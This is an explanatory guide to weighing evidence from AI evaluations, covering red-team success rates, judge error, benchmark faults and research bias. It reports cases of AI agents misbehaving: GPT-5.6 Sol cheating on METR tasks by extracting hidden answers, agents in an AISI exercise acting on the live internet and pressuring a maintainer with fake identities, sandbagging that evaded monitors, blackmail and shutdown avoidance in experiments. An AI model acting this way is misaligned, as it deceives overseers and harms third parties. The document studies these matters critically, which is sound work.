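Many of the results in a system card come from red-teaming. Each result records specific attempts to make one version of a system fail, and someone's judgment of whether they succeeded.

One documented successful attack shows that the system, as the testers had set it up, can fail in that way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", which needs no statistics. A failed attempt shows much less, because the weakness may not exist or the testers may have lacked the time, skill or luck to find it. It is evidence that the weakness is absent only if the testers would probably have found the weakness had it existed.

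### Why success rates are hard to compare

Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attempts that worked, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it usually means the share of goals achieved, where a goal is a single harmful request. Studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

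1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 2% chance per attempt, the result depends almost entirely on K:

| Attempts per goal | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

Two teams could therefore test the same model and truthfully report success rates of 2% and 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published study with a similar problem. It compared two attack methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the other, they judged a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the two figures can't show which method was better.

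Knowing the number of attempts isn't always enough to convert a success rate per attempt into a success rate over several attempts. Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none. The average is 2%, but over 50 attempts the success rate is about 43%, compared with 64% if every request had a 2% chance. An accurate conversion requires the results for each request.

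The formula can still help interpret a good score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one set of automated prompt-injection tests, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate per attack therefore fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, the chance of an attacker succeeding at least once in 50 attempts would have fallen from 85% to 10%. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI instead counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. Comparing the two kinds of score directly would repeat the Llama 2 study's mistake.

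Whoever judges the responses also affects the rate. The judge is often another language model, which makes two kinds of mistake:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes recognised) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it measures a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. On the first system, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures. In practice, researchers found that two automated judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

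The choice of attacks can also favour one model. For one of its Astra tests, OpenAI used a fixed set of attacks that automated attackers had designed to defeat its earlier models. As OpenAI acknowledges, the earlier models did worse partly for that reason. Training against the same attackers could also give Astra an advantage, which OpenAI reduced by taking half the attacks from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers that adapted to the model's answers, which is better evidence of progress.

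### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A rate of almost 5% is therefore still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level of confidence. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

With 300 unsuccessful attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 1%, and with 3,000 it falls to about 0.1%. Even a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that received a million similar requests daily.

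This limit applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. Sixty failed attempts in English are weak evidence about attacks in other languages, and a determined attacker won't choose methods at random. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card, stating that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What to look for in a test report

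Six facts determine what a result means:

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A model can change under the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched |
| Safeguards | A test of the model alone says little about a product with extra filters. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without its production safeguards |
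| Number of tries | A 2% chance per attempt can become 64% |
| Tools | Internet access or specialised software can let a model do things it otherwise couldn't |
| Judge | A lenient or inaccurate judge changes the rate without any change in the model |
| Testers' access | People who can read a model's raw reasoning can find problems that people with an ordinary account would miss |

Many reports leave out some of these facts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the context of the tests. Only seven gave any information about the testers' access and resources, and only three about how the testers were chosen and paid. None got full marks on either point. The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. Some recent reports are more complete, including METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5.

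### One model, three time horizons

The rule for scoring a test can affect the result more than anything the model does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

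GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
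| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the range where METR trusts the test |

In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating, a model's success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The choice of rule had a much larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because, without the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

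None of the three scoring rules gives a clean measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure shows how much the model achieves without cheating, but probably understates what it can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If cheating counts as success, finding a loophole earns the same credit as doing the work. METR also thinks its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

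The choice between the two figures could easily have changed the headlines. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Readers who saw only that figure might conclude that OpenAI had fallen behind, while those who saw only 270 hours might conclude that it had made an enormous leap.

METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR's view that the model couldn't fully automate AI research therefore rests partly on OpenAI's own results.

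### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise involving seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

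In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of any resulting harm. The case is strong evidence that such behaviour is possible, because AISI could examine full records of what the agents did, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules. Scientific American published the same figures but took them from AISI's report, so its article isn't independent confirmation.

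Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that would fit this result, where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. The formula assumes that the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate, but neither was true. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so some runs influenced others. The models also behaved very differently:

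| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the figure might have been around 21%. The 4.5–14.4% range is best read as the minimum uncertainty, even about a repeat of the same exercise.

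It says almost nothing about the rate in ordinary use, because the test differed in several ways:

- AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public can't buy the models in that configuration.
- The task was to break into a system, which few customers ask for.
- Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.
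- AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.

Most of these differences probably raised the rate. The faulty prompts don't explain all the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of people using AI agents would give a meaningless number, but a far lower rate could still matter when millions of people use them.

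The count of 10 may also be incomplete. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, and discovered the problem only when its general security system detected unusual traffic. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and human experts, and is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional.

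### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a result in either direction. If testers make too little effort to bring out what a model can do, which is called weak elicitation, the model usually looks less capable than it is or its safeguards look stronger than they are.

| Problem | Effect on the result | How the risk looks |
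|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well because it recognises a test | Too little misbehaviour | Too low |
| The model behaves badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real | Too much misbehaviour | Too high |
| The model deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging") | Scores for ability too low | Too low |
| The model uses its knowledge of the test to cheat | Scores for ability too high | Too high |
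| Testers use poor prompts, few tries or weak tools | Too few successes | Too low |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models can tell tests from real use. Working with researchers at AISI, the team collected 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

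Li and colleagues asked each model directly, so they treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections and may not resemble a company's private traffic.

Measured awareness can also depend on which model wrote the conversations and which questions are used. The models tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use, whichever model was judging. A set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's score by up to 0.08, more than the 0.05 gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately and developed a statistical adjustment for which model had written each conversation. These steps improve the measurement of awareness, but they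 don't correct a safety test that awareness has already distorted.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in just one model. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but doesn't prove it wrong.

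Developers often count how many times a model mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned this significantly more often than earlier models. The count is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic reports for Mythos 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

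### Attempts to correct for awareness

One approach is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI built its simulation of a coding agent at such a company on Petri, an Anthropic tool, and says models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often than with Petri itself. AISI also ran summaries of its own staff's real coding tasks through the simulation. If a model still recognises the test when the task is real, the clue is probably in the simulated surroundings.

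OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number and variety of tasks make this evidence more convincing than a handful of invented scenarios. But OpenAI's employees may use the model differently from its customers, and the flags don't count misbehaviour that the monitoring system missed.

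Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of doing this. Some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, increased modestly, while other results changed little. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it was. Anthropic offers another explanation, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case suppressing the signals would weaken a defence that also works in real use. The correction was also incomplete, because the method reduced the model's stated recognition of tests more than its unstated recognition.

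Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it sandbags without being told to. But it does mean that finding no sign of sandbagging in Astra's written reasoning is only weak evidence that the model tried its best.

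METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported them and would therefore probably catch worse tendencies too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to hide it. This concern is reasonable, but it makes test results hard to use, because a fall in misbehaviour could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides more. Evidence about how well the monitors work would help to tell which.

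### How much effort did the testers make?

A low score on a test of ability is at best a lower bound on what a model can do, because other people might get better results from it. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, ten independent tries give a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. A user who can recognise the correct answer would find the model far more useful than its 30% score suggests.

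Testers can check for weak elicitation by trying harder and seeing whether the score keeps rising. When Li and colleagues did this in their study of awareness, scores rose as they combined more questions, up to about five to seven, and then levelled off. If a score is still rising when the time or money runs out, the model's real limit is probably higher than the score shows.

In its exercise, AISI used strong elicitation, giving the models internet access and turning off the filters to learn what they could do at their most capable. This made the test more informative about what a well-equipped attacker might achieve but less informative about what ordinary customers would encounter. An analyst has to decide which of these matters before choosing a test to rely on.

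### Who controls the test and the findings?

Contracts and laws vary, so the table gives only the usual arrangements:

| Tester | Who chooses the test | Who can publish | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | The developer can decline to run a test or release its result, unless a law requires it |
| Paid contractor | The developer, or both under a contract | The developer; the contractor only if the contract allows it | The contractor can turn down the work, and the developer can hire someone else |
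| Government institute | The institute, within the access it has | The institute, subject to confidentiality; the developer may also quote the findings | The developer can deny special access where no law requires it |
| Independent group | The group, within its time and access | The group, sometimes after a review by the developer | The developer can deny special access; the group can decline to give a verdict |

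Developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Contractors can bring skills that a developer lacks, but they want repeat business, which gives them a reason not to embarrass a client. They also need to find real faults to justify their fees. Analysts can weigh those incentives only if a report discloses how the contractor was chosen and paid, and Staufer and colleagues found that few reports do.

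Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and they may get access that the public doesn't have. AISI could test models with the cyber filters off because the developers treat it as a trusted partner. But an institute that needs this cooperation has some reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also has an interest in showing that its work is necessary. In its report, AISI describes the incident as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, but also admits that its own choices partly enabled that behaviour. The admission deserves more weight than the claim about its purpose. AISI plans to have METR carry out an independent review.

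Independent groups differ in how much access they have and how freely they can publish. Researchers who use an ordinary account can choose their tests and publish without permission, but they have to work with the safeguards on and can't see the model's raw reasoning. METR could see the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but needed OpenAI's approval for its report. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it didn't change any conclusions or the tone as a result. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

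METR was free to publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that is now public, so it would be hard for OpenAI to suppress an unfavourable result from running the released model. OpenAI could have blocked criticism based on internal documents, so the absence of such criticism is much weaker evidence than the absence of unfavourable test results. METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same terms.

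## How much weight can a research paper bear?

Many of the tests described so far reached the public as research papers. A paper usually explains its method more fully than a system card or a news story, so readers can look for its weaknesses themselves. How hard anyone else looked before publication depends on the kind of paper:

- **Preprint.** The authors post the paper online. The site's moderators check that it looks like research and suits the subject, but not whether it is right.
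- **Workshop paper.** A few reviewers read a short paper, often quickly, and decide whether it deserves discussion at a small meeting.
- **Peer-reviewed paper.** A journal or conference asks several experts to examine the method and the argument. They can demand changes or reject the paper, but they rarely repeat the experiments or inspect the raw data.

Reviewers can miss errors, such as the inverted division in the workshop version of the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues. A paper's prominence is no substitute for review either. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* concerns a much-discussed preprint on AI and scientific discovery by a former doctoral student. The university took formal action over the preprint to limit the effects of misconduct. The student had thanked two well-known economists in a footnote, and some readers may have thought the economists vouched for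 the results.

Peer review is often too slow for analysts, but some safeguards don't depend on reviewers. Researchers can preregister a study by publishing what they will measure before they start, so they can't later pick the most flattering result. They can also release their data and code. A preprint with these safeguards may deserve more trust than a reviewed paper without them.

### What different study designs can establish

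The design of a study limits what it can show, however carefully the researchers carry it out.

| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A novice follows a chatbot's advice and completes an experiment | This can happen | How often it happens, and whether the novice needed the chatbot |
| Benchmark | Two models answer the same 300 questions about laboratory work | Which model does better on those questions | Whether a higher score helps anyone in a laboratory |
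| Observational study | Students who use chatbots more complete more experiments | Chatbot use and success go together | Whether keen students simply do more of both |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which students get a chatbot | The average effect on these students, within a margin of error | The effect on other people, tasks and models |

One successful red-team attack proves that a safeguard can fail, so a randomised trial isn't always necessary. But an official who wants to know how much a chatbot adds to what people could do with a search engine needs a trial, or something close to one.

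### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked.

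The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

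So few people succeeded that four more successes in the language-model group would have brought the ratio to about 1.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

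The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval also ends at 2.62, but it comes from a different calculation.) Under this model, the chance of any improvement is 85.5%. That is a reason to suspect a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after they found the main one had too little data, and the interval includes both no effect and a lower chance of success.

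The trial doesn't even rule out the effect that Hong and colleagues expected. Their planning figures imply a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside both intervals. A headline saying that the paper shows chatbots don't help novices would go beyond the evidence, and so would one saying that it shows they raise success by 42%.

The results for individual tasks need similar care. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to the models improved performance on this task. But excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection random assignment gives, and testing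 four separate tasks carries up to about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

The language-model group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a person who gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The result still suggests that the models helped people get started.

The low success rate is a firmer finding than the comparison. Only four of 77 novices completed the sequence in eight weeks, even with models whose safety filters were off (95% Wilson interval, about 2% to 13%). Models that beat experts on written tests didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't tell when an answer was wrong or what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

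Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. This comparison is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants chose how much to use the models.

### Why the result ages quickly

Most participants with language models relied on those available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since released several more generations, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A trial that finds no clear effect does not set an upper limit on what later models can do, and users have had another year to learn how to question them.

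Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They supplied a stocked laboratory and split the work into separate, simplified tasks, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But their participants were beginners who worked alone, had four hours of training with language models and could use the models only during sessions. A determined group would face different obstacles. The trial is most useful as a baseline. Researchers could repeat the same tasks with current models and measure what had changed.

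### Experiments on deceptive behaviour

Most laboratory studies of scheming are demonstrations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee's signing and found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising.

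Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. One of their criticisms is that the settings are contrived. In a well-known experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after reading emails that revealed an affair. The researchers who ran it acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A popular story about GPT-4 has a similar flaw. The model supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing.

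Many studies also lack a hypothesis that the results could contradict. In one experiment on sandbagging, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. That result fits the simpler explanation that models follow instructions. Other researchers told models to finish problems at all costs and to shut down, then reported that some avoided shutting down. Summerfield and colleagues propose a control with a harmless cover story, such as contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If a model ignored the shutdown instruction in 10% of runs and the dessert instruction in 9%, the experiment would mostly have measured how models handle contradictions.

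The third criticism is that researchers mistake ability for tendency. If a model deceives people when a prompt pushes it to, it is able to deceive. But estimating risk in ordinary use depends more on whether, and how often, it would do so without such a prompt.

Defenders of these experiments reply that an existence proof is a useful warning. One team found that a model under pressure made an illegal insider trade and then hid it from its manager. The researchers called their single example an existence proof and declined to draw conclusions about how likely such behaviour was. A bank that reads their paper can add checks before it gives a model access to a trading account, even without knowing how often models behave this way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think the findings point to worrying behaviour.

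The reply works for the insider-trading study because nobody had told the model to lie. It is much weaker for the sandbagging experiment, which shows only that models can underperform when asked to.

Since Summerfield and colleagues published their critique in July 2025, the AISI incident and the transcripts from X have weakened the objection that such behaviour appears only in invented scenarios. The point about frequency still holds, because neither source shows how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

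Summerfield and colleagues found no sign that any of the main studies they cited as evidence for scheming had passed formal peer review. They released their own critique as a preprint too. They note that not every criticism applies to every paper, and that many teams already share their code and data.

### Errors in widely used tests

A benchmark can mislead even when everyone uses it honestly, because some of its questions may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. For each one, the model reads a description of a software bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and removing the faulty ones.

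Many faulty problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

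The 59.4% applies only to those 138 problems, which make up 27.6% of the set. OpenAI picked them because a model kept failing them, so they were more likely than the rest to be faulty. The audit found that at least 82 of all 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. An analyst who saw scores levelling off might have concluded that models had stopped improving, when they were running out of fairly solvable problems.

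The same audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes the models look stronger than they are. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests make models look weaker, and nobody can tell from a total score how far the two errors cancel out.

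OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In its follow-up audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of these were too easy because their tests didn't check the whole fix. The best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

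Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its FrontierMath problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of all the problems in the benchmark, including those that Epoch removed.

| Test | Problems the percentage covers | Faulty problems |
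|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently, out of 500 | 82 (59.4%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, though engineers reviewed only the 286 suspicious ones | 200 to 249 (27.4% to 34.1%) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | All 300 original problems | 128 (43%): 123 corrected, 5 removed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest | All 50 original problems | 19 (38%): 12 corrected, 7 removed |

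Scores on the old version of FrontierMath aren't comparable with scores on the new one. Ranking models that were tested on the same version is safer, provided the errors affected them all equally. Developers may also have an advantage. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified are easier to believe, however, because it was criticising a test that it had built and promoted.

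### Who writes and pays for the research

Interest bias can affect which questions researchers ask as well as how they answer them. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

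If the paper's totals mean what they appear to mean, about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety. But company researchers concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that includes persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and invented facts. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to publish research that could hurt sales or attract regulators.

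The universities' figure was 6%, so academics largely neglected the same subjects, but for a different reason, since they lack the companies' usage records. Even a company's own data can be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations, covered people who used its app but not businesses that built products on its models.

These percentages are rough. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for keywords, which misses papers that use other terms, and they couldn't count studies that companies didn't publish. They also run a project that campaigns for more disclosure, and the result supports their campaign. Their data end before most of the growth in AI agents, and the balance of subjects may have shifted since.

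Company research is also cited far more often than university research. Strauss and colleagues found about 78 citations per company paper on generative AI and 22 per university paper, after dividing credit for papers with authors at several institutions. An analyst who starts with the most-cited work will therefore tend to see the risks that companies chose to study.

Funders can influence a paper without writing any of it. Two funders of the laboratory trial, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI developers) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. This is easier to accept because the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. The researchers lowered the threshold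 for success in one task after the trial, but they did so without knowing which group would benefit.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from April 2025, had none of those protections. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, and urged organisations to adopt AI-powered defences. Two of the four authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

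The figure came from a list of 2,811 attacks, of which the paper linked 2,272, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. Its table names eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so Siegel and colleagues had counted every attack by any group they labelled as a user of AI. If a group had used a chatbot once to polish an email, all its attacks would have counted as AI-driven. LockBit alone supplied 815 of the attacks, and the share would have been 52% if it had not been labelled AI-enabled.

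The evidence for the labels was also weak. For several of the groups, the paper cited advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but none of the advisories mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. Other problems are visible in the paper itself. The text attributes 155 attacks to one group and 189 to another, but the table reverses the numbers. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both are malicious programs from 2017 that spread by conventional means.

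The figure circulated for months anyway. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" 80.83% of the attacks and that the number was based on comprehensive, real-world data. MIT's name probably helped it spread, although a university may publish working papers without outside review.

Security researchers reviewed the paper in late October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the claim about the groups' use of AI was untrue. MIT's business school replaced the paper with a note saying it was being updated. Siegel replied that its main points were that criminals' use of AI is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare.

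His reply doesn't defend the 80%, and a single figure for a two-year period can't show an increase. Reports after the PromptLock episode showed that criminals do use AI in extortion, but the paper gives no usable estimate of how often. A usable estimate would require evidence from individual attacks, such as recovered code that calls a language model or records of a criminal's conversations with a chatbot.

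## How do analysts grade and combine sources?

Intelligence officers, medical researchers and climate scientists have each developed rules for grading evidence that guard against weak claims, such as the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Nobody designed these rules for AI, and each set suits it poorly in different ways.

### The Admiralty code

The Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the claim. NATO forces still use versions of it. The definitions here follow the US Army's field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006).

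| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An analyst following the PromptLock story might have graded ESET's description of the code B2, because ESET had a good record and its description made sense, though nobody else had confirmed it. Once NYU's researchers recognised the code as their own, the grade would have risen to B1. The separate claim that PromptLock was "in the wild" might have started at C3 and dropped to C5. A screenshot from an unknown account on X gets an F, which means only that the account has no track record.

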